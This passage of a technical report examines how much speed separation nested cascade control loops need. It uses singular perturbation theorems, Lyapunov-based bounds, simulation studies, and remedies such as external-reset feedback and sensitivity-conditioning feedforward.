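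In the early 1960s, A. I. Klimushchev and N. N. Krasovskii proved a result about stability. The modern form of their result is that if the reduced system and the boundary-layer system are both exponentially stable, and f and g are smooth enough, then there is a number ε* > 0 such that the full system is exponentially stable for every ε between 0 and ε*. Exponential stability means that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential. As ε approaches zero, the full system's rate of convergence approaches that of the reduced system.

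Control engineers took up these results in the late 1960s, with Petar Kokotovic among the first. They had long been dropping small time constants from their models without recognizing this as singular perturbation. Kokotovic warns that a controller designed on the simplified model can make the real system unstable. The theorem rules this out only when ε is below ε*.

For linear systems the conditions are easy to check. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, writes the system as

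dx/dt = A11·x + A12·z and ε · dz/dt = A21·x + A22·z,

where the A's are matrices, or plain numbers if x and z are single quantities. The fast part is stable if all the eigenvalues of A22 have negative real parts, and the slow part is stable if the same holds for

A11 − A12·A22⁻¹·A21.

The slow part does not need to be stable on its own. In the previous section's runaway process, A11 is the positive growth rate g, yet the reduced system is stable because the controller acts through the inner loop. Vidyasagar mentions a similar case in machine learning. In actor-critic methods, one component chooses actions while another estimates how good they are, and both keep adjusting. The combination can be unstable when the two adjust at the same speed, yet stable when one is fast enough.

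The word "exponentially" in the theorem matters. Consider a weight on a spring with friction proportional to the cube of its speed, so that small swings meet almost no friction. The weight still comes to rest, but more and more slowly, and therefore not exponentially. Now let the spring's force act through a fast element with time constant ε. For small swings the friction is negligible and the equation for s, in suitable units, is

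ε·s³ + s² + 1 = 0.

The characteristic polynomial has no term in s, so the system fails the Routh test for every ε. The lag adds a little energy to each swing, and at small amplitudes the friction is too weak to remove it. The weight ends up in a small permanent oscillation whose amplitude shrinks with ε but never reaches zero. No ε* exists here, even though each part comes to rest on its own.

The theory also requires f and g to stay the same, which is easy to overlook because the standard form assumes it. *Stability criteria for singularly perturbed impulsive linear switched systems* (Haidar, Chitour and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that switch between several sets of equations, or modes. One motivation is a steel mill in which a metal strip passes through a row of rolling stands. The angles between the strip and the axis of the mill are usually fast variables, but whenever the tail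 of the strip leaves a stand, the angle at the next one becomes slow. With such switching, stability of the parts does not imply stability of the whole, even if the fast variables stay fast and the slow ones stay slow. This is less of a problem if every mode lasts long enough for the fast transient to die out, because the transients then have too little time to affect the slow variables.

### A formula for ε*

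Getting a number for ε* requires measuring how strongly the two parts disturb each other. The standard method uses Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is zero at equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing whenever the system is away from equilibrium, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. A system that has such a function near its equilibrium is stable there.

The composite Lyapunov method combines a Lyapunov function for the slow part of a system with one for the fast part to form a Lyapunov function for the full system. Ali Saberi developed the method with his adviser, Hassan Khalil, and presents it in the opening chapters of his thesis, *Stability and Control of Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (1983). According to the thesis, two earlier attempts were narrower. Grujić showed that a combined function exists but did not use it to estimate anything, and Chow's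 method required the fast part to be linear.

Let V be a Lyapunov function for the reduced system and W one for the boundary-layer system. Let ψ measure how far the slow state is from equilibrium, and φ how far the fast state is from its quasi-steady value. Five constants then describe the system.

| Constant | What it measures |
|---|---|
| α1 | how quickly V falls when the fast state is at its quasi-steady value |
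| α2 | how quickly W falls, on the stretched clock, when the slow state is frozen |
| β1 | how much a lag in the fast state can hold up the fall of V |
| β2 | how much the slow state's movement back to equilibrium can hold up the fall of W, by shifting the target |
| γ | how much the fast state's own lag can hold up the fall of W, by moving the slow state and so the target |

Saberi allows ε to appear inside g as well, and this adds to β2 and γ. The composite function is a weighted sum, (1 − d)·V + d·W, with d between 0 and 1. Its rate of change is at most

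−(1 − d)·α1·ψ² + [(1 − d)·β1 + d·β2]·ψφ − d·(α2/ε − γ)·φ².

The first and last terms favour stability and the middle one opposes it. Only the last term contains ε, and it becomes arbitrarily strong as ε shrinks. The sum is negative for all values of ψ and φ, other than zero for both, when

4·d·(1 − d)·α1·(α2/ε − γ) > [(1 − d)·β1 + d·β2]².

Solving for ε gives a limit that depends on d. It is largest at d = β1/(β1 + β2), where

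ε* = α1·α2 / (α1·γ + β1·β2).

ε* increases in proportion to how strongly stable the fast part is. If the slow state affects the fast one but the fast state does not affect the slow one, β1 and γ are zero and the formula sets no limit. This is correct because a one-way connection between two stable systems cannot make either of them unstable.

The weight that gives the largest ε* may not give the best estimate of how large a disturbance the system can recover from. Saberi discusses this trade-off and applies the method to an electrical generator connected to a large grid. The physics of the generator fixes ε, so he uses the composite function to estimate which starting states return to equilibrium.

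For smooth systems with exponentially stable parts, Saberi proves that suitable constants always exist near the equilibrium. In other cases, someone has to check them. *Fixed-Time Input-to-State Stability for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Composite Lyapunov Functions* (Tang, Krstić and Poveda, 2024) extends the method to systems that must settle within a fixed time from any starting point and that face continuing disturbances. For these systems, stability of the two parts is usually not enough, and the theorem also requires explicit bounds on their interaction.

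### How far the formula is from the true limit

The vessel makes a good test because its true limit is known. Take V = x²/2 and W = y²/2, where y = z − x is the gap between the steam cut and its target. From the two equations of the vessel,

dV/dt = −x² − xy

dW/dt = −y²/ε + y² + xy.

With ψ = |x| and φ = |y|, all five constants equal 1, so ε* = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The formula guarantees stability for R above 2.

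The true system is stable at every R, and part of the discrepancy is visible in the two lines above. The mixed terms are −xy and +xy. The formula replaces each of them with |x|·|y|, as if both always worked against stability. In fact they have opposite signs, and with equal weights they cancel. The composite function then changes at the rate

−½·x² − ½·(1/ε − 1)·y²,

which is negative for ε below 1. Using the signs thus lowers the required R from 2 to 1.

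The rest of the discrepancy comes from the choice of V and W. For ε of 1 or more, no weighting of these two functions works, because the y² term in dW/dt is no longer negative. A different function removes the limit altogether. The quantity x² + ε·z² changes at the rate

2x·(−z) + 2z·(x − z) = −2z²,

so it never rises, whatever the value of ε. It stays constant only while z is zero, and z cannot remain at zero unless x is zero too. The vessel therefore settles for every ε.

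The same formula applies to two cascades from the previous section that do have a stability limit. For the runaway process in Picallo and colleagues' example, α1 = α2 = β1 = 1 and β2 = γ = 2, so ε* is 1/4. For the pair of loops with integral action, V and W are the quadratic functions that fall at a rate equal to the squared distance from rest, which gives α1 = α2 = 1, β1 = β2 = 2.24 and γ = 2.12, so ε* is 0.14.

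| Cascade | Ratio that the formula requires | True stability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two ideal loops | 2 | none |
| Runaway outer process | 4 | 1 |
| Integral action in both loops | 7.1 | 1.325 |

Other choices of V and W would change the middle column and could lower some of its entries. Each entry is a sufficient ratio, so a cascade that falls short of it may still be stable. In these examples, the ratio could drop by a factor of four or five before the cascade became unstable. Tang and colleagues, using a method of the same family, describe their value of ε* as "somewhat conservative".

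One way to narrow the gap is to include ε in the Lyapunov function, as in x² + ε·z². *Lur'e Lyapunov Function and Absolute Stability Criterion for Lur'e Singularly Perturbed Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) does this for linear systems with nonlinear elements in the feedback path. The user chooses an upper limit for ε, and the method tests whether the system is stable for every ε up to that limit. The conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can check, but they require a separate calculation for each system instead of a readable formula.

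### A bound for loops that act in steps

Digital controllers and iterative algorithms act in steps, and fewer results exist for them than for continuous systems. Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, write the two parts as

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ·S(x(t), z(t)) and z(t+1) = F(x(t), z(t)).

The number δ scales how far the slow state moves in each step, so a small δ plays the role of a small ε. In their view, most earlier results for such systems either prove only that a suitable δ exists or give bounds that are highly conservative and too complicated to use. Their own bound is

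δ̄ = c_S·(1 − c_F) / (L_FIX·L_S·(c_S + L_R)),

and the system converges for every δ that is below both δ̄ and 1.

| Constant | What it measures |
|---|---|
| c_S | the fraction of its distance from equilibrium that the reduced system is sure to remove in one step with δ = 1 |
| 1 − c_F | the fraction of its distance from the quasi-steady state that the fast part removes in one step |
| L_FIX | how far the quasi-steady state moves when the slow state moves by one unit |
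| L_S | how much an error of one unit in the fast state changes the slow state's step |
| L_R | how much the slow step changes, in the reduced system, when the slow state changes by one unit |

The proof follows two distances, that of the slow state from equilibrium and that of the fast state from its quasi-steady value. In each step, the new value of each distance is at most a weighted sum of the two old ones. Carnevale and colleagues collect the four weights in a matrix,

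| New distance | Weight on the old slow distance | Weight on the old fast distance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 − δ·c_S | δ·L_S |
| Fast | δ·L_FIX·L_R | c_F + δ·L_FIX·L_S |

and show that repeated multiplication by this matrix shrinks both distances exactly when δ is below δ̄.

The argument uses no composite Lyapunov function, but its bound has the same form as Saberi's. Setting α1 = c_S, α2 = 1 − c_F, β1 = L_S, β2 = L_FIX·L_R and γ = L_FIX·L_S turns Saberi's ε* into δ̄. The two bounds also share a weakness. Distances have no sign, so the matrix adds up every influence of one part on the other as if it were harmful. For a version of the vessel whose controllers act in many small steps, both bounds require R to be above about 2.

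Carnevale and colleagues test the bound on feedback optimisation, in which a controller adjusts a plant's inputs to minimise an objective that depends on the plant's outputs, without waiting for the plant to settle. Their plant has three inputs and three outputs. In each step, every output closes a fraction κ of the gap to its input, where κ is a random number between 0.1 and 0.9. The objective is quadratic, with curvature between 1 and 5 depending on the direction. With δ = 1 the system was unstable, although the same controller would converge if the plant responded instantly. With δ = 0.999·δ̄, just below the bound, the system converged.

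The simulations do not test the wide range between these two settings, but the true limit for this plant is simple enough to find by hand. If the smallest and largest curvatures are exactly 1 and 5, the bound is δ̄ = κ/10. The loop's stability in each direction depends on a quadratic equation, and it follows that the system converges whenever δ is below 0.6, whatever the value of κ.

| κ | Bound δ̄ | True limit | True limit divided by bound |
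|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

An engineer who trusted the bound would have a stable controller, but one about eight times slower than necessary. With κ = 0.5 and δ at the bound, the error takes about 57 steps to shrink to 37% of its starting value. With δ = 0.3, half the true limit, it takes about 7.

The bound covers cases that a hand calculation does not, including nonlinear systems whose five constants can be estimated. Carnevale and colleagues also prove it for random systems, where the fast part only has to approach its quasi-steady state on average. In one test, the plant jumps to its target with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise does nothing. The formula stays the same, with that probability in place of 1 − c_F, so a fast part that responds in one step out of ten is treated like one that closes a tenth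 of the gap every step.

### Why the rule of 4 to 10 does not follow

The stability theorem cannot give a single ratio for every system, because ε* depends on the system. For example, the reduced system of the runaway process, with growth rate g and controller strength k, has the time constant τc1 = 1/(k − g). Saberi's formula then requires R to be above 2k/(k − g), while the true limit is g/(k − g). When g is half of k, the formula gives 4 and the true limit is 1. When g is 80% of k, they are 10 and 4, and both grow without bound as g approaches k. The formula gives 4 in the example of Picallo and colleagues by coincidence.

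The theorem is also about stability, and a good response requires more separation than stability does, as the loops with integral action showed. Tikhonov's theorem is closer to what an engineer cares about because it concerns how well the real response matches the intended one, but it proves only that the mismatch vanishes as ε does. In the vessel, the largest mismatch is 14% of the setpoint change at R = 4 and 7% at R = 10. The mathematics gives no reason to accept one and reject the other, so the handbook range rests on practical judgement.

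These theorems do not cover dead time. They apply to differential equations in which the rates of change depend on the present state, but dead time makes those rates depend on a past state. An engineer can replace the delay with a chain of short lags and apply the theory to that, but the resulting ε* applies only to the approximate system.

Kokotovic recommends designing for the reduced system first, because it captures the dominant behaviour, and dealing with the fast part in a second step. For a cascade, the second step is to simulate the system or calculate its poles with the actual inner loop included. This check replaces ε* and also shows how well the response is damped.

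## How much separation designs have needed in practice

The evidence behind the handbook range of 4 to 10 comes mostly from simulations and from engineers' accounts of their plants. In the simulations, a cascade whose equipment never changes can work at ratios below 4. Ratios of 5 to 19 are worth using when the valve or the process may behave differently after tuning. No ratio protects against a move so large that the valve cannot keep up.

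### What cascades gained on an analog computer

Franks and Worley (1956), in *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control*, compared cascade control with a single loop in an analog computer simulation. Their process was a chain of five first-order lags. The inner part always had lags of 10, 1 and 1 seconds. The outer part had a main lag 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 3, 5 or 10 times the inner part's 10-second lag, and a second lag one tenth as long as its own main lag.

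They scored each response by multiplying the size of the error by the time since the disturbance and adding up the products, so lingering errors counted most. For each process and kind of disturbance, they searched for the best controller settings, which generally took 40 to 50 runs. The table shows how many times lower the cascade's score was than the single loop's.

| Lag ratio | Setpoint change | Disturbance in the outer process | Disturbance in the inner process |
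|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (the maximum) | above 7.4 (the maximum) | below 400 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 400 |
| 10 | 3 | below the maximum | 2,000 (the maximum) |

For the other ratios, they plotted curves without stating numbers. The advantage for setpoint changes shrinks below a ratio of 1 and disappears at 0, where there is no outer process and both controllers act on the same variable. A single controller then handles disturbances better.

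Two of the three advantages peak at a ratio of 1, where the two main lags are equal. These are lags of the equipment, and the inner controller can make its loop much faster than the equipment is on its own. With proportional control only, the inner process would reach the edge of instability at a period of 5.7 seconds, while the whole chain under a single controller would reach it at 25 seconds. The inner loop can thus be about four times as fast as the single loop it replaces, even at a lag ratio of 1.

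The figures of 400 and 2,000 are so high largely because the scoring method heavily penalises a slow return to the setpoint. The benefit is smaller when measured by peak error. McMillan (2015), in *Tuning and Control Loop Performance*, reports that a cascade can cut the peak error from an inner disturbance to 12% of the single loop's if the outer process settles by itself, 2% if it accumulates its input, and 1% if it runs away. These percentages are for an inner dead time 0.6 times the outer one.

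McMillan finds the largest reduction when the two lags are equal, whereas Franks and Worley find the largest benefit for inner disturbances at a ratio of 10. The results probably differ because McMillan holds the ratio of dead times fixed. In Franks and Worley's 1956 process, the outer part's second lag grows with its main lag, from 1 second at a ratio of 1 to 10 seconds at a ratio of 10. A second lag acts much like dead time, so as the ratio rises, the inner loop responds further ahead of the outer one.

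The 1956 results are a best case because Franks and Worley left out dead time and the delays of pneumatic controllers, retuned for every kind of disturbance, and never changed the process after tuning. They measured how much a cascade can improve control, but did not look for the separation at which it begins to oscillate.

### Slowing the inner loop step by step

McMillan also ran a simulation that bears more directly on that question. The outer process had a 10-second dead time and a 40-second lag, and the inner process had a 1-second dead time and a 4-second lag. He slowed the inner loop in six steps and recorded how the outer variable responded to a setpoint change of 10% of the measurement scale.

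| Inner closed-loop time constant | R | Overshoot, as a share of the setpoint change | Time to reach the setpoint | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 12.5 | 10% | 36 s | 104 s |
| 2 s | 5 | 18% | 36 s | 104 s |
| 4 s | 2.5 | 27% | 36 s | 144 s |
| 8 s | 1.3 | 39% | 42 s | 235 s |
| 16 s | 0.6 | 50% | 49 s | 423 s |
| 32 s | 0.3 | 62% | 61 s | 836 s |

The first two columns depend on how one reads McMillan's labels. He labels each run by the inner time constant as a fraction of the "upper time constant", from 0.02 to 0.80, and in his text he treats that fraction as 1/R. If that reading is right, the fourth run, where he sees the response become noticeably oscillatory, would have R = 5.

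The response times and overshoots fit a different reading, in which the fractions refer to the outer process's 40-second lag and the outer loop has a closed-loop time constant of 10 seconds, equal to its dead time. A hand calculation on these assumptions gives an overshoot of 11% for the first run and 34% for the fourth, close to the published 10% and 39%. An outer loop with a closed-loop time constant of 40 seconds could not reach its setpoint in 36 seconds. If the fractions referred to the 10-second time constant, the fourth run would overshoot by only about 16%.

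On this reading, the cascade remains stable even at R = 0.3, but it takes eight times as long to settle. Raising R from 5 to 12.5 reduces the overshoot but does not make the response settle sooner. Tight tuning of the outer loop causes part of the overshoot at every ratio. McMillan notes that filtering the setpoint would have removed it in the runs with a fast inner loop.

An engineer who cannot speed up the inner loop can weaken the outer controller. McMillan (1982), in *Effect of Cascade Control on Loop Performance*, derived equations for cascade performance from simulations of several types of process. According to Vassnes, one of them multiplies the outer controller's proportional band by

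A · (TCi/TCo) + B · (TDi/TDo) + C.

The proportional band is the inverse of the controller's gain, so a wider band means a weaker response. TC is a time constant and TD is a dead time, with i for the inner loop and o for the outer. For a process that settles by itself, A and B are both 0.4. For one that accumulates its input or runs away, A is 1 and B is 0. The constant C also depends on the type of process.

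When the inner time constant grows from a tenth of the outer one to half of it, the multiplier rises by 0.16 for a process that settles by itself and by 0.4 for the other two types. A slow inner loop therefore calls for more weakening when the outer process does not settle by itself.

### Why the ratio drifts after tuning

In these simulations the equipment stayed as it was when the engineer tuned it. In a plant, the gain of a process, meaning how strongly it responds to a given input, can change with wear, load or operating point. For idealised loops, the closed-loop time constant is inversely proportional to this gain. If the engineer designs for a ratio R0, and the inner gain then changes by a factor a and the outer gain by a factor b, the ratio becomes

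R = R0 · a/b.

In the steam-heated vessel, a worn valve might halve the inner gain. If the vessel is also only half full, the same steam heats the liquid twice as fast, so the outer gain doubles. A design ratio of 10 then drops to 2.5, and a design ratio of 4 drops to 1.

Variation in valve gain alone can use up most of the separation between the loops. McMillan states that the local gain of most control valves varies by more than a factor of 5 over their range. An engineer who tuned the flow controller where the valve is least sensitive would risk making the inner loop unstable, because the tightest settings that Skogestad recommends tolerate a gain increase of only about a factor of 3.1. The safe choice is to tune where the valve is most sensitive, but the inner loop is then five times slower where the valve is least sensitive, which reduces a design ratio of 10 to 2.

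Changing the instruments can also lower the ratio. McMillan lists heavy signal filtering, large valve actuators, slow controller execution and slow wireless transmitters among the causes of a sluggish inner loop. A wireless transmitter adds, on average, a dead time of half its update interval. In one of his tests, a transmitter that reports every 16 seconds adds 8 seconds to a flow process's dead time of 0.5 seconds. Under Skogestad's rule that a closed-loop time constant should be no shorter than the dead time, the shortest advisable time constant for the flow loop rises by a factor of 17, from 0.5 to 8.5 seconds.

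### How much margin a changing plant needs

Vassnes based his proposed lower bound of 5 on simulations of such changes. He tuned both controllers for a nominal plant, then simulated 36 variants of it without retuning. The variants combined three inner gains (nominal, doubled or reduced), three outer gains (nominal, doubled or halved) and two values for each of the two dead times (nominal or longer). Every run included a setpoint change and two disturbances.

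His cost function gives the movement of the signal a weight of 0.564 relative to the accumulated error. He chose this weight so that, for one plant that never changes, the cost is lowest at the setting Skogestad's tuning rules prescribe, which has an R of only 1.5. He then looked for the outer time constant with the lowest average cost over all 36 variants.

The table gives the best R for five of his seven nominal plants. The other two differ from the one in the first row only in their gains and give almost the same results. The third column shows R under Skogestad's tight settings, with no allowance for change. In the last column, the outer process settles by itself instead of accumulating its input.

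| Outer dead time | Inner dead time | R at tight settings | Best R, inner gain may fall to a quarter | Best R, inner gain may fall to a tenth | Best R, outer process settles by itself, inner gain may fall to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 5.1 |

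Dead time in the outer process partly explains the high ratios. A controller cannot usefully act faster than the total delay in its loop. In the fourth row, this limit alone makes the outer loop 4.5 times slower than the inner one, even with no allowance for changing gains. The allowance for change is the best R divided by the ratio at tight settings. It is 3.1 to 3.7 when the inner gain may fall to a quarter, 3.1 to 5.5 when it may fall to a tenth, and 1.7 to 2.1 when the outer process settles by itself.

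A process that accumulates its input needs more margin because the outer controller's integral action adds a second accumulation to the process's own. When the process settles by itself, Skogestad's rules match the integral action to the process lag, leaving only one accumulation in the loop. This agrees with the larger weakening that McMillan prescribed in 1982 for processes that do not settle.

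The best R is a compromise that leaves the worst variants oscillating. In the first row, the design ratio is 5.5, but it drops to about 0.7 if the inner gain falls to a quarter while the outer gain doubles. Vassnes's plot of the worst variant shows many oscillations before it settles. A larger R would reduce the oscillation but slow down the variants in which nothing has gone wrong.

His cost curves rise steeply when the outer loop is too fast and gently when it is too slow, so he concluded that it is safer to err towards a slow outer loop. He found no simple formula for the best ratio and could not set an upper bound.

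The exact numbers do not carry over to other plants. All the nominal plants belong to one simple family, and Vassnes calibrated his cost function on only one of them, without checking whether the function gives the same robustness on others. He also counts all 36 variants equally, and the inner gain is at its lowest value in a third of them. In a plant where the gain rarely falls that low, the best ratio would be lower.

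R also depends on the choice of τc2. In most of his plants the inner process has no dead time, so his rule of setting τc2 equal to the dead time would make the inner loop infinitely fast. He set τc2 to 1 instead. A faster inner loop would have raised R without slowing the outer loop.

### Large moves

A drop in gain lowers R for moves of every size, while limits on the valve lower it only for large moves. Every valve is limited by its fully open and fully closed positions, and Skogestad notes that a valve with an electric motor also has a maximum speed.

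Suppose the motor on the steam valve needs 60 seconds to travel from closed to fully open. The flow loop has a closed-loop time constant of 3 seconds and the outer loop one of 30 seconds, so R is 10. A first-order loop starts each move at a speed equal to the size of the move divided by the loop's time constant. For a move of 5% of the valve's travel, this is 1.67% per second, which is the motor's maximum speed. Larger moves start at that same speed and hold it for a time.

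| Valve movement | Time to cover 63% | Effective R |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 3 s | 10 |
| 20% | 7.6 s | 4.0 |
| 50% | 19 s | 1.6 |
| 100% | 38 s | 0.8 |

An engineer who tests this cascade with small steps will find nothing wrong, but a large disturbance makes the outer controller move the flow target faster than the valve can follow, and the loops begin to oscillate. As the swings shrink, the valve keeps up again, R recovers, and the oscillation dies out. McMillan describes this in his Control Global columns as a "burst of oscillations" after large and fast changes. McMillan therefore advises engineers in his book to test the outer loop in both directions, with disturbances and setpoint changes about as large as they expect in operation. Some aircraft oscillations that involve the pilot also occur because control surfaces cannot move as fast as the pilot commands.

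The position limit also causes a problem called windup. When the valve is fully open, the flow cannot rise, but the outer controller's integral action keeps raising the flow target while the liquid is too cold. Suppose it adds 30 kilograms an hour to the target for every minute that the liquid is one degree too cold, and the flow is stuck at its maximum of 400. If the liquid stays two degrees too cold for ten minutes, the target climbs from 400 to 1,000. The valve will not begin to close until the target is back below 400, which by integral action alone takes another ten minutes with the liquid two degrees too hot. Proportional action shortens the overshoot but does not remove the accumulated excess.

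These faults leave different traces in a plant's recorded data:

| Cause | Flow and flow target | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| R too low for all moves | The flow follows the target late, in rounded curves | Small and large disturbances die away at the same relative rate |
| Speed limit | The flow rises and falls in straight lines of equal slope, while the target moves faster | Appears only after large moves, and its period shortens as the swings shrink |
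| Position limit with windup | The flow stays flat at its limit while the target moves far beyond it | The flow remains at the limit after the outer variable has crossed its setpoint |
| Sticking valve | The valve stays still and then jumps | Continues at a steady size without any disturbance |

Real records can show several of these cases at once. Plotting the flow with its target is essential because the temperature alone may look much the same in the first three.

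Franks and Worley raised the setpoint by 70% of scale in their start-up tests, and the controller output stayed at its position limit for most of the response. About 95% of the error score built up during that time, and the cascade did no better than the single loop.

Designers usually protect against windup by signalling to the outer controller's integral action when the valve has reached its limit. In a scheme that Skogestad describes, the outer controller compares its flow target with the actual flow only while the valve is at a limit, and uses the difference to stop the integral from accumulating. It doesn't use the difference during normal operation, because the flow always lags its target a little. External-reset feedback, which uses the measured flow all the time, also prevents the burst of oscillations caused by a limit on the valve's speed.

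### The price of a large ratio

If the inner loop is already as fast as it can be, a larger R means a slower outer loop. For disturbances that the inner loop cannot remove, such as cold feed in the vessel, the cost rises steeply. Under Skogestad's tuning rules, when the outer process accumulates its input, the total error after such a disturbance is proportional to

(τc1 + θ)²,

where θ is the effective delay in the outer loop. In the first of Vassnes's plants, θ is 1.5, and the allowance for changing gains raises τc1 from 1.5 to 5.5. The total error in the nominal plant then becomes 5.4 times as large.

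The delay also multiplies when engineers stack several loops. With n layers and the same ratio R between neighbours, the outermost loop is R^(n−1) times slower than the innermost. In Skogestad's example of a distillation column, a downstream unit sets the target for a composition controller, which sets the target for a temperature controller, which sets the target for a flow controller.

| Ratio between neighbours | Slowest loop compared with fastest, four layers | Slowest time constant if the fastest is 10 seconds |
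|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 times slower | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 125 times slower | 21 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 times slower | 2.8 hours |

Stacks of this depth are common. In Control Global, McMillan counts five layers in an ordinary reactor temperature control, because a modern valve positioner can contain two loops of its own. If each loop is 4 times faster than the one outside it, the innermost of five loops is 256 times faster than the outermost. At a ratio of 10, it is 10,000 times faster. The ratios need not be equal, so an engineer can keep a wide separation where gains drift most and a narrower one elsewhere. Making the innermost loop faster also allows every outer loop to run faster at the same ratios.

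Wide separation can make oscillation in the inner loop tolerable. McMillan describes valve positioners that oscillate with a period of about 2 seconds inside a temperature loop whose process has a time constant of 60 minutes. The process weakens the oscillation by a factor of about 11,000, so the temperature sensor does not register it, although the oscillation wears the valve. Some operators of reactors with strongly heat-producing reactions have deliberately used oscillating jacket-temperature loops, because the aggressive tuning gave them tighter control of the reactor.

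Some designers have given up the cascade when they could not separate the loops' speeds enough. In some small bioreactors the jacket holds about as much liquid as the vessel, and the heat from cell growth changes very slowly, so McMillan recommends controlling only the jacket temperature. The pressure of a liquid polymer responds faster than a valve can move, so he advises against an inner flow loop and recommends having the pressure controller act directly on a variable-speed drive or on a valve with a faster actuator.

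## Designs that stay stable without separation

Two nested loops of similar speed can be stable if the inner controller uses a prediction of how its target will change. This prediction requires a model of the process, and a bad enough model brings the oscillation back. Simpler remedies require less knowledge of the process, but they only increase the separation between the loops' speeds or reduce how much separation the cascade needs.

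### Remedies that need no process model

The simplest remedy is to slow the outer loop. The engineer only has to measure the two closed-loop time constants, but this remedy weakens control of the outer variable. It does not help if the process diverges faster than the inner loop can respond.

Speeding up the inner loop raises R without this drawback, but usually requires better equipment. In McMillan's wireless flow loop, a transmitter that reports every second instead of every 16 seconds would cut the shortest advisable time constant from 8.5 seconds to 1 second.

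External-reset feedback changes how the outer controller accumulates error. An ordinary proportional-integral controller for the steam-heated vessel can be written as

target = K·e + b, with τI · db/dt = target − b.

Here e is the temperature error, K is the gain, and b is a bias that slowly follows the controller's own output. As long as an error remains, the target stays above or below b, so b keeps moving. This is integral action, and τI sets its speed. External-reset feedback replaces the target in the second equation with the measured steam flow:

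τI · db/dt = flow − b.

Nothing changes while the flow matches its target, but if the flow falls behind, the bias b can only follow the actual flow. In the earlier windup example, with the flow stuck at 400 and the liquid two degrees too cold, suppose K is 60 kilograms an hour per degree and τI is 2 minutes. The bias then settles at 400, so the target settles at 520 however long the shortage lasts, instead of climbing past 1,000 in ten minutes. The proportional part, K·e, can still move the target suddenly.

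The same signal path also helps when nothing is stuck. For a first-order inner loop, it multiplies the rate at which the outer controller accumulates error by τI/(τI + τc2). If a worn valve slows the inner loop, the outer controller therefore accumulates error more slowly, and no one has to retune it.

In the pair of proportional-integral loops that was unstable at equal speed, external-reset feedback changes only the s³ coefficient of the characteristic equation, from N to N + 1. By the Routh test, this lowers the minimum separation needed for stability from 1.325 to exactly 1.

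| Separation N | Lowest damping ratio, ordinary integral action | Lowest damping ratio, external reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative, so the oscillation grows | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

External-reset feedback needs an accurate measurement of the inner variable and an inner loop that reaches its target. If the flow controller has no integral action and settles at 98% of its target, b settles at the actual flow and the outer controller stops correcting too early. At a flow of 300 kilograms an hour, the target is 306, and this shortfall of 6 leaves the liquid 0.1 °C too cold.

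### Telling the inner loop where its target is going

Picallo and colleagues call their feedforward method sensitivity-conditioning. With x for the slow state and z for the fast one, it changes the equations to

dx/dt = f(x, z)

dz/dt = g(x, z) + S·f(x, z).

The term g(x, z) is the inner loop's ordinary motion towards its quasi-steady state h(x). The sensitivity S is how far h(x) moves when x moves by one unit, and f(x, z) is the speed of x, so their product is the speed of h(x). Adding this product makes the inner state move along with h(x) while g closes any remaining gap. At rest f is zero and the added term vanishes, so the equilibrium does not change.

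S can be calculated without a formula for h(x). Because g(x, h(x)) = 0 for every x, differentiating gives

S = −(∂g/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂x.

The method evaluates both derivatives at the current state.

For the steam-heated vessel, with x as the excess temperature, z as the cut in steam and time in units of τc1, the inner equation is dz/dt = −R(z − x), and S is 1. Since f = −z, the conditioned equation is

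dz/dt = −R(z − x) − z.

The gap z − x now shrinks at the rate R regardless of how the temperature changes. The poles are −1 and −R, both real, so the cascade does not oscillate at any R. At R = 0.25, this eliminates the ordinary cascade's 44% overshoot and reduces the slowest time constant from 8τc1 to 4τc1. The conditioned cascade is still no faster than the inner loop, because the added term compensates for the motion of the temperature but not for a sudden change of setpoint.

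Picallo and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Near an equilibrium, the poles of the conditioned system are the poles of the reduced system and the boundary-layer system combined. If both of those systems are stable, the conditioned system is also stable, without requiring ε to stay below a bound ε*.

In the two-PI example, the inner target is minus the outer variable minus its accumulated error, so it moves at the rate

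−(inner variable) − (outer variable).

Adding this to the inner variable's equation changes its four weights from −1, −1, −1, −1 to −2, −1, −2, −1. The inner accumulated error needs no extra term, because its resting value is zero wherever the outer loop is. The characteristic equation becomes

(s² + s + 1)² = 0.

Each factor is the equation of one loop on its own, with a damping ratio of 0.5. The two loops run at the same speed and no longer destabilise each other.

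### How accurate the added term has to be

To add the term, a controller must know how fast the outer state is moving, how the inner steady state depends on it, and how strongly the actuator moves the inner variable. In a cascade the second item is easy, because the inner steady state is the target that the outer controller computes. The other two depend on the process. Multiplying the added term in the two-PI example by a factor m shows how much error the design tolerates:

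s⁴ + (1 + m)·s³ + (2 + m)·s² + 2s + 1 = 0.

The Routh test gives m² + 4m − 1 > 0, so the system is stable when m exceeds 0.24.

| Added term, as a share of its correct size | Lowest damping ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | negative, so the oscillation grows |
| 24% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 150% | 0.35 |
| 200% | 0.31 |

Even a crude estimate of the term makes this cascade stable, but a good response requires a fairly accurate one. Underestimating the term by half does more harm than overestimating it by a factor of two.

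Picallo and colleagues also prove that, under conditions that make both parts stable from every starting point, a bounded error in the added term causes only a bounded deviation. This guarantee is weak because the error grows with the motion of the outer state and may not stay bounded. Omitting the term also counts as an error, and the two-PI example is unstable without it.

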